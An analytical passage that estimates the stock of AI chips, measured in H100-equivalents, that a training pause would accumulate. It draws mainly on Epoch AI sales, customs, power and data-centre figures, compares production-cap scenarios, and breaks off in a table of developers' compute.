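# How large a stockpile of AI chips a training pause would build up, and how much a production cap would shrink it

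## What a training pause would and would not store up

A training pause is a halt to the training of AI models more capable than those that already exist. People who favour one mostly want time, either to learn how to make stronger systems safe or to write rules for them before anyone builds them. In the version usually discussed, the public keeps using existing models and chip factories keep running. If such a pause lasts two years, developers resume training with the chips they started with plus two years' worth of new ones, and they can attempt a far larger training run than was possible before. How much computing power would have built up by then, and how much less would there be if governments had also limited chip production?

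An AI chip is a processor that performs a vast number of multiplications and additions at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. Thousands of chips do this together for weeks. After training, the weights stay fixed, and serving users (called inference) means running their questions through those weights to produce answers.

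Training and serving a model consist largely of the same arithmetic, so the same chip can do either, but they place different demands on it. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) modelled the cost of serving a model at a given speed, and had to include the speed of the chips' memory and of the network between them as well as their arithmetic. A chip generating an answer spends much of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory.

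The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips delivered so far and still usable. Annual output is the computing power of the chips delivered in one year, which adds to the stock. Record chip sales reflect annual output, but how much computing power developers can train with when a pause ends depends on the stock. The stock keeps growing as long as new chips add more computing power than retired chips remove, even if annual output has stopped growing.

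Retiring old chips currently has little effect on the size of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated deliveries, leaves out retirements because the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever. That is reasonable while output grows fast, but it would become less so in a long pause with output held down, because old chips would make up a larger share of the stock and more of them would be wearing out.

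### Counting in H100-equivalents

A count of chips would mislead, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For each type of chip the conversion is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ the same figure for the H100)

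The total is the sum across chip types, measured in H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI abbreviates to H100e. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so each one equals about two-thirds of an H100.

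"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic less precise but faster, and halving them roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the large developers now widely use that format for both training and serving models. "Dense" means that the figure excludes the speedup some chips get from skipping zeros.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, uses the same name for a slightly different unit. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits, which puts the H100 at about 15,800. Multiplying the H100's 8-bit rating of 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832, so the two methods agree on any chip rated at 8 bits. For a chip that can only do 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed, and AI 2027's method would give the chip twice as much weight.

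The H100e is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. It is weakest as a measure of serving users, which depends heavily on memory and networks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A stockpile measured in H100e may therefore understate what its newer chips can do. This also applies to some training, because in reinforcement learning a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and generating those attempts is the same kind of work as serving users.

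### More chips, better chips, better algorithms

During a training pause, factories can still deliver more chips, designers can release better ones, and researchers can find algorithms that reach the same capability with less computing power. The compute stock includes the gains from more and better chips, but not those from better algorithms.

The H100e reflects both the number of chips and how powerful each one is. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled because the mix shifted towards more powerful models.

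Growing budgets have mattered more than better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies at about 70% a year, against a gain of about 30% a year in what a dollar of chips can do. Epoch AI also divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the dollars spent on them. The result rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, nearly three years. The contribution of better chips is easy to overestimate. Under *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics card. The latest card was four times as good as its predecessor at running models, so three such steps would let a billion dollars buy 64 times as much computing power.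 Nvidia's generations of graphics cards have come about two years apart, however, so three years would normally bring only one or two.

Any estimate of how capable the first model after a pause would be should account for better algorithms. They are not part of the stockpile because nobody manufactures or ships them, and a limit on chip production would not directly affect them. How fast they would improve depends on what the pause forbids. A rule against large training runs would still let researchers experiment at small scale, but AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out in *Cruxes for overhang* that some improvements can only be discovered, or only help, at larger scales.

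Developers would not gain experience from training runs during a pause. AI Impacts gives the example of a training run of 10²⁸ operations, which would go better if the same developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A developer coming out of a pause would have the chips for the larger run but would not have learned from the smaller one. People who model AI progress disagree about how much this would hold the developer back.

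### What kind of pause, and what "current output" means

A pause could cover more than training, or only some of it. If it also stopped deployment, users would lose access to existing models, and companies would lose much of their reason to buy chips. A ban on all research would also slow progress in algorithms. Most proposals are narrower and cap the computing power used in any one training run.

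How a ceiling ends matters as much as how high it is. AI Impacts observes that if a ceiling lasts and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it makes no difference. Accumulated chips become a problem when the ceiling ends suddenly, because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress repeals it. AI Impacts would prefer a ceiling that rises in steps, or one that allows a large run once it has passed safety tests, since developers would then draw on the new chips gradually.

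People who say that chip production would "continue at its current level" during a training pause may mean any of three things.

People who discuss a training pause may have any of three levels of chip production in mind. Production could be frozen at today's yearly rate, so that each year of the pause adds as much computing power as the last year before it. It could also be held below that rate, or it could keep growing on its present trend. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A training pause with no limit on production is an unconstrained pause. A production cap is any legal limit on how much new AI computing power may be made in a year, so a freeze is a cap set at the current rate.

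The three cases diverge quickly. In an invented example, the stock is 100 units when the pause begins, and output was 50 units in the year before. If output stays at 50 units a year, the stock reaches 200 after two years. If output is held to half that rate, the stock reaches 150. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, the two years add 125 and then about 312 units, and the stock ends near 540.

A cap also has to specify its unit. According to Epoch AI, performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continued, a law that froze the number of chips made each year would still let annual output of computing power grow by 60% a year. Only a cap set in a unit of computing power, such as H100e, would hold that output constant.

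The unconstrained case assumes that investors would keep paying for ever more chips even though models had stopped improving. AI Impacts lists several ways in which AI progress leads to further progress. Better models bring in revenue, and the promise of better ones attracts capital. A pause would weaken both, so chip output might fall below its trend even without a cap. A stockpile estimate that assumes trend growth is therefore best read as a high one, especially for a longer pause.

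### Where the chips would be

Most chips that have been sold but are not yet running are waiting to be installed, though some sit in warehouses because the electricity grid cannot supply enough power to run them. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e of chips had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were running at that point if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

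Nearly all the rest would be in use, because existing models keep running during a training pause, and for most of 2026 their users wanted more computing power than they could get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But more recently, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that some developers have begun to resell rented chip time they cannot use, and that prices for multi-year rentals are falling. The evidence is thin, since it comes from brokers describing a market that is still small. It does show on a small scale what happens to chips when training stops. Those who rent them owe the same amount whether or not the chips are busy, so they look for other users. If there were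 too few such users, buyers would eventually order fewer chips, and the stock would grow more slowly.

So the chips' holders would mostly use them to serve customers during the pause, and could return them to training when it ended. Developers already divide their chips between these uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and training took more than half of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, with the rest used to serve customers.

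Developers would face limits on switching chips from serving customers to training. A chip moved to training stops earning money from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, and Epoch AI notes that when a cloud company sells access to a developer's models on its own machines, the developer may be unable to reassign those machines to research. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. The compute stock is therefore the most that could go into training after a pause, and any single developer would control only part of it.

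### Why the size matters

The worry is usually called "overhang", a word people use loosely. AI Impacts applies it to any situation in which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules let them. A reader commenting on the same piece uses it instead for the gap between the chips needed to train a model and those needed to run it. The reader guesses that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train and perhaps eight to run. That gap exists with or without a pause. In the narrower sense that matters for a stockpile, compute overhang is how much more computing power is available when training resumes than when it stopped. If every chip were free for training, it would equal the growth of the stock. The stock multiple is the stock at the end of the pause divided by the stock at the start, so it is 2 if the stock has doubled.

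Those who fear a sudden jump expect this quantity to be large and developers to use it at once. Two years of progress would arrive in a much shorter time, perhaps just as models neared dangerous capabilities, which is when AI Impacts argues that time for safety work is most valuable. Those who think the worry is overstated doubt that a pause would leave so many extra chips, or that developers could turn them into capability so quickly. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes two claims that are often conflated. The stronger is that a pause would do more harm than good because of the overhang, and the weaker is that a pause would help less than a naive estimate suggests. If the stock grew by half, that could support the weaker claim but hardly the stronger one, which would be much harder to dismiss if the stock grew tenfold.

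Without an estimate of the stockpile's size, both sides can cite the same shortage of AI hardware. The essay took the recent shortage as strong evidence against a jump that would remove all or nearly all the remaining bottlenecks to superintelligence. The commenter who imagined the three generations of graphics card drew the opposite conclusion, that if developers lack chips, a pause that supplies more of them should produce a spike. The two readings are compatible, because chips could become several times as plentiful and still be too few for everything developers wanted to do with them.

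## What sales records say a year of chip output adds

In 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips delivered about 13 million H100e, twice the stock that existed when the year began. In the twelve months to mid-2026 they delivered roughly 19 to 21 million, which brought the stock to about 32 million. Nobody publishes these totals, so Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts. The method works much better for some designers than for others. Nvidia has disclosed a fair amount about how many chips it sells, AMD and Huawei have disclosed much less, and Google and Amazon have mostly built chips for their own data centres rather than for sale to outside customers.

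### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's accounts contain a line called Compute, which covers AI chips and the servers around them and leaves out networking equipment such as cables and switches. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group gets from that line to a count. Its researchers set aside a few per cent of the revenue for software and cloud rental. They divide the rest among Nvidia's chip models, relying mostly on what the company's executives told investors each quarter about which chips were selling. Then, for each model:

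H100e = (revenue from the model ÷ average price per chip) × H100e per chip

The quarter that ended on 26 January 2025 is the easiest to follow, because Nvidia stated how much it had earned from one new generation of chips, called Blackwell. The figure was $11 billion. Blackwell prices are less certain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said that a single B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Analysts put a full rack of 72 at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but part of that pays for networking. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, with a midpoint of about $37,000. A B200 performs 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so:

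$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips

297,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 750,000 H100e

The same revenue gives about 840,000 H100e at the bottom of the price range and about 660,000 at the top. Nvidia's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters, and about 65 of this quarter's 91 days fell in 2024. If Nvidia shipped at a constant rate, it shipped about 212,000 of the chips in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's table lists 201,000 for that quarter.

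For the previous generation, called Hopper, which includes the H100, the estimated number of chips sold depends heavily on the assumed price. Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI added up Nvidia's Hopper revenue quarter by quarter and got about $126 billion, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. Rounding and revenue from complete servers could each explain some of the gap. Epoch AI settled on average prices that fall from about $31,000 in 2023 to about $26,000 in 2025.

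Huang's statement also allows a check on the result. Epoch AI's model has Nvidia shipping 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, while Huang gave figures of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia now counts each of the two pieces of silicon in a package as a separate chip. Converted to H100e, the model is too high by 0.3 million on Hopper and too low by almost 1.2 million on Blackwell. The net shortfall is about 8% of a running total of about 11.4 million.

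The agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's researchers in effect adjusted their estimate to fit Huang's number. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, they found in January 2026 that their code had been using higher prices than they intended. Correcting the error put the Hopper estimate above what Nvidia appeared to have disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. Blackwell is a better test, and the estimate for it was about 15% too low.

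### The other four designers

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which manages their manufacture, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Its executives said custom processors made up around 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of this to Google. TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI works one out from the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. It estimates that a TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price as gross profit, Google pays $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000.

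The estimate also depends on a guess about how the money divides among TPU versions, which matters more than the price. In January 2026 Epoch AI consulted experts and revised its assumptions, mainly about how quickly production switches from one version to the next. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5% and its estimate of spending by 3%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%, because it now counted more of the chips as newer versions.

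AMD combines sales of AI chips and ordinary server processors in its data-centre revenue. It disclosed that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI had to estimate their share for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the share fell from about half of data-centre revenue at the end of 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025, after new American export controls and weak demand for one model.

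Estimates of Huawei's output rely on outside analysts' chip counts because there is no revenue model for the company. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000. Epoch AI favors the SemiAnalysis figure, which comes from the most detailed work, and suspects that the government counted only chips made entirely within China. Using the Commerce Department's figure instead would greatly reduce estimates of China's computing power, but would lower estimated global output in 2025 by only about 3%.

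Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Amazon figures. Amazon does not report quarterly revenue from its Trainium chips, so the researchers first used satellite data and Amazon's own statements to estimate how many chips were at two large sites built for the AI developer Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. They estimated that these sites held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. They then guessed what fraction of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites (70% to 85%) and what fraction of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60% to 90%). A model built on these guesses gives a total of 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

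Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate was higher still, at 2.5 million, and its researchers wrote in the database that they were "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million chips had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The January estimate had been 1.8 times Amazon's figure, a larger error than any in the Nvidia figures. Amazon's figure is itself uncertain, since "landed" could mean delivered or already running. It also excludes Trainium3, which Amazon released at the end of 2025, and Amazon's pre-Trainium2 chips might have numbered from 200,000 to a million in 2024.

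In the world total, the Amazon correction removed nearly 0.8 million H100e, about as much as the TPU correction had added.

### Output by designer, and the latest stock

The table below adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates as they stood at the end of January 2026, with Amazon's entries lowered to the corrected count. Those estimates run only partway into the fourth quarter of 2025, so the fourth-quarter column is a reconstruction that assumes Nvidia and Google kept delivering at their October rate through December. For Nvidia, this scales 722,000 H100e in 26 days up to 2.56 million in 92 days. For AMD, the column reuses the third-quarter figure.

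| Million H100e | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 (reconstructed) | 2025 | Share of 2025 output | Stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.70 | 1.90 | 2.37 | 2.56 | 8.5 | 65% | 13.2 |
| Google | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 21% | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 5% | 1.0 |
| AMD | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Huawei | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.7 |
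| All five | 2.58 | 2.91 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 13.2 | 100% | 19.8 |

The rows differ slightly from the totals because of rounding. The table splits annual estimates for Huawei and half-yearly estimates for Amazon evenly across quarters, so their equal quarterly figures don't show that production was steady.

The reconstruction fits Epoch AI's own total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimated that the stock tripled during 2025 and that the computing power added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The table implies ratios of 3.0 and 2.6. The second ratio would be slightly low if Nvidia's deliveries kept rising after October.

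About 6.7 million H100e had been delivered before 2025, and deliveries in the first two quarters of that year brought the total to about 12.1 million. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li found that the 8-bit computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold over the following twelve months. That puts the mid-2026 stock at about 32 million H100e and output over those twelve months at about 19 million.

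A second method gives a slightly higher estimate. If output in each of the first two quarters of 2026 followed the recent trend and was 2.5 times that of the same quarter a year earlier, the year's output would be about 21 million and the stock would be between 33 and 34 million. The two methods share most of their data, so their agreement does not rule out an error in the underlying counts.

At either figure, a year of output equals about 60% of the stock. But output rose during the year. In the first half of 2026 the designers delivered close to 12 million H100e, an annual rate of about 24 million. A law that froze production at "the current level" would therefore permit about a fifth more output if it used the latest half-year as its base instead of the latest full year.

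Google's share of AI chip output has probably grown since 2025. Broadcom shipped nearly 5 million H100e of TPUs in the year to the start of August 2026, if shipments in the one quarter without a published figure were between those of the quarters before and after it. That would be nearly a quarter of total output, up from about a fifth in 2025.

### Doubling every seven months, or every nine

Epoch AI first published its sales database on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the total at more than 15 million H100e. The quarterly estimates reach that level around the end of September 2025, so the stock roughly doubled over the next nine months.

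Around the same time, Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. These rates correspond to doubling times of 7.0 and 9.1 months, respectively (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual growth)).

Most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from their starting dates. Both trends track quarterly sales, although the January headline was about total capacity. The January trend starts in 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023. Nvidia and Google together delivered about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, roughly a sixfold increase. Part of that increase came from the switch from the A100 to the H100, which has about three times the 8-bit computing power.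 Juniewicz and You's later trend leaves out the surge, which makes it the better guide to what factories would add during a pause starting now. The choice of trend matters more for a longer pause. Over two years, 3.3-fold annual growth compounds to almost elevenfold, and 2.5-fold growth to just over sixfold.

Total capacity and quarterly sales can also grow at different rates, which makes the January headline easy to misread. Over a year, the stock grows by a factor of 1 + (the year's output ÷ the stock at the start). In 2025 the factor was 1 + 13.2 ÷ 6.7, or about 3, because the year's output was about twice the starting stock. In the year to mid-2026 the factor was 2.6. If output grew at a constant rate for long enough, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too. After a surge like that of 2023, the stock grows faster than output for some time.

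Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests it may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Prices in its database support that explanation. During 2025 Nvidia's customers moved from the B200 to the B300, which has more memory but the same 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's conversion. The B300 costs about $43,000 and the B200 about $37,000, so buyers who switched paid 16% more for the same number of H100e. Spending on chips could therefore rise faster over that period than computing power measured in H100e.

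By contrast, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, roughly May to July, and the average TPU rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that quarter's shipments at about 800,000 chips, totaling 2 million H100e. A new model, the TPU 8i, may have contributed to the increase per chip, since it began shipping in volume that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

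Broadcom's revenue makes the estimate of 800,000 chips plausible. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives $16.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the quarter. If custom processors were still about 65% of that, and Google bought 78% of them, as the bank HSBC expected for 2026, Google spent around $8.5 billion. That is about $10,600 per chip, within Epoch AI's estimate of $9,800 to $14,700 for a TPUv7.

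A rise of a million H100e in one quarter from a single supplier is large compared with the roughly 6 million that the whole industry delivered in an average quarter of early 2026. Broadcom told investors to expect AI semiconductor revenue of $21.7 billion in the following quarter, a further 30% increase.

The same figures show why spending is a poor measure of the computing power added in a year. Google paid Broadcom a little over $4,000 per H100e, while buyers of Nvidia's B300 paid about $17,000, though the two prices do not cover quite the same equipment. If Epoch AI wrongly credited some of Google's spending to Nvidia, it would substantially underestimate the computing power that money bought.

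### How far off the totals could be

For most entries in the database, Epoch AI's 90% interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 100,000 chips has a range of roughly 67,000 to 150,000. Nvidia's intervals are narrower. The estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is 541,000 B300s, with a range of 461,000 to 638,000. Google's TPUv7 was just entering production then, and its estimate of 51,000 has a proportionally wider range of 24,000 to 78,000.

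Errors in separate entries partly cancel in the total, but an error in the assumed price of a Blackwell chip would skew every Blackwell quarter in the same direction. The best reason to think the world total is off by less than a factor of 1.5 is that Nvidia makes up two-thirds of it, and Nvidia's own figures were within 8% of the model's. Intervals of this kind also account for little of the error that a flawed method could cause. For example, Epoch AI was relatively confident about its Amazon estimate a week before Amazon's announcement.

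Epoch AI leaves out some chipmakers, but believes that their chips provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has said that it deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably old models, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper, but probably sold far fewer. Cambricon, a Chinese designer that Epoch AI added during 2026, sold about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025, equivalent to only about 29,000 H100e. The missing share could grow, since Broadcom has also begun shipping chips designed for OpenAI.

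Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes its estimate of the stock too high, whereas omitting some makers makes it too low. Nvidia and Google had delivered about 1.6 million H100e before 2024. If all of those chips had since been scrapped, the mid-2026 stock would be only 5% smaller. The errors from omitted makers and retired chips are therefore both small compared with the uncertainty about prices and product mix.

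Some companies' financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each company's shipments evenly across its financial quarter. When shipments double within a quarter or two, as Broadcom's did, this dates some of them too early. The error affects a full-year total much less, and the total stock of chips even less.

The H100e is also only a proxy for real performance, but Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which a pause would postpone.

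### What Nvidia's Rubin chips will change

Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its financial quarter in July 2026. The 2.5-fold trend therefore does not include Rubin chips.

With the arrival of Blackwell, the computing power of Nvidia's quarterly AI chip deliveries doubled, from 0.83 million H100e in the third quarter of 2024 to 1.70 million in the first quarter of 2025, while the number of chips rose by only 14%, from about 1.07 million to 1.21 million. At 2025 prices, a dollar spent on B200s bought about 1.75 times as many H100e as a dollar spent on Hopper chips. If Rubin brings a similar improvement, annual output in H100e could rise sharply even if Nvidia's revenue and chip production hardly change.

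The estimates will probably also be less certain for a while. Epoch AI will need Rubin's average price and its share of Nvidia's revenue, and these figures are least reliable when a product is new. Any count that Nvidia announces will need to be halved, because the company counts two chips per Rubin package, as it does for Blackwell. The choice of base year would also matter for a production cap set in H100e. A cap based on the year to mid-2026 would hold output at a pre-Rubin level, which Nvidia could reach with far fewer of the new chips. A cap based on a year of full Rubin production would allow a much larger stockpile.

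## How much of the new computing power could be used for training

The mid-2026 stock of about 32 million H100e is a count of chips sold, and far less than that could go into one training run. Customs records, power figures and surveys of data centres help show how much less. They also provide a check on the sales totals, but only a partly independent one, because Epoch AI compiled most of this evidence too.

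### What customs records can confirm

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan, where factories package the silicon together with its memory. Epoch AI's Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz used that bottleneck to build a database of chip imports, as 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. They trace the chips to their destinations through customs records and add the chips that China makes for itself. By their figures, 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% when measured by number of chips, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

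Ordinary trade statistics would not have shown this. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reasoned in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production to account for what it uses. Official figures for 2023 recorded $40 billion of chip imports, about 3% of the world total. Most of the missing chips presumably arrived inside servers and other finished goods, which customs offices record under other headings. Any estimate of AI chips based on customs data therefore depends on which headings the researchers include.

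The customs data are little help in checking the sales totals, because the United States could still have 72% of the chips if Epoch AI had counted twice as many as exist. An estimate of smuggling provides one check on the total. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. That implies about 2 million H100e in China, or 10% of the 20 million delivered worldwide, which matches the customs share. This is mild support for the total at best, since the same group made both estimates and its smuggling estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

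A survey of known sites, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), supports this. It found about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, but the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on such sites and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because little is known about China's computing infrastructure.

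Smuggling distorts the national shares much more than the world total, because Nvidia records the sale wherever the chip ends up. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At 1 to 1.4 kilowatts per H100e, that would be roughly 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e, towards the top of Juniewicz's range.

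A chip's location also doesn't determine who can train with it. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips located abroad and used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, but a customs database would list those servers as being in Southeast Asia.

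### How much electricity a year of chips needs

A data centre draws more power than its AI chips do, because it also has to run ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. A common rule of thumb is to double the chips' rated power:

power needed = H100e × (rated watts per chip ÷ H100e per chip) × 2

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and each H100e of the older chips needs about twice that, or 1.4 kilowatts. The B200 draws about 1,000 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s, so with the same doubling it needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. The B300 has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but draws up to 1,400 watts, so it needs about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. If most new chips fall between the B200 and the B300, the 19 to 21 million H100e delivered in the year to mid-2026 need between 15 and 23 gigawatts.

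Actual sites vary around that range. The Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts for 700,000 H100e when Epoch AI assessed it. That is 1.6 kilowatts each, which is high because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, appears to use much less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 1.5 million H100e and describes the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt, which would mean under 0.7 kilowatts each. Doubling may therefore allow too much power for the newest buildings. The January estimate reported by The Decoder, that 15 million H100e required over 10 gigawatts, also comes to about 0.7 kilowatts each, but it probably left out the overhead, since most of those chips were older.

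The available evidence on whether that much power is being connected covers only part of the world. Epoch AI tracks individual data centres with satellite images and public records, and its entries for just over 40 sites add up to about 9 million H100e by the middle of 2026, including openings then due within weeks. The same sites had under 2 million a year earlier, so they added roughly 7 million H100e in twelve months, more than a third of what the designers delivered. This is the best physical check on the sales totals, because a site survey may miss chips but is unlikely to count chips that don't exist. It therefore gives a minimum for the stock of a little over a quarter of the sales figure.

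Developers also plan to add a lot of power. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, and Anthropic had 1.4, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give each of them 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so the two would add 7 to 9 gigawatts in a year. That would be enough to run more than a third of a year's chips, though the two companies used only 15% to 20% of the world's running capacity at the start of 2026. This evidence makes a large and lasting power shortfall less likely, though it doesn't prove that power is keeping up everywhere.

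Even without a shortage, some chips will always be waiting to be installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chips, before any cloud company has them, which would add to the delay. At the delivery rate of early 2026, a three-month lag would leave about 6 million H100e of the mid-2026 stock not yet running, and a six-month lag would leave about 12 million.

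A training pause would give builders time to work through such a backlog. Chips that lacked power in the first year could be running by the end of the second, so an ordinary delay would leave only the last few months of deliveries without power. A persistent shortage would idle more chips. If, to take an invented example, each year's new chips needed 20 gigawatts and utilities connected only 15, a quarter of those chips, about 5 million H100e at current output, would go into storage each year and stay there.

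Owners short of power could also unplug their oldest chips. Replacing H100s with B200s gives a site about 1.8 times as many H100e for the same electricity. But the new chips would then replace old ones instead of adding to the stock.

Political decisions can also keep chips out of use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same 8-bit speed, so these chips equal about 600,000 H100e, or 2% of the mid-2026 stock. A change of policy in Beijing could release this stockpile quickly.

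### How much one developer could use

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power, owned or rented, each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table's last column compares the central estimate with the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming installation took three months.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
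| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
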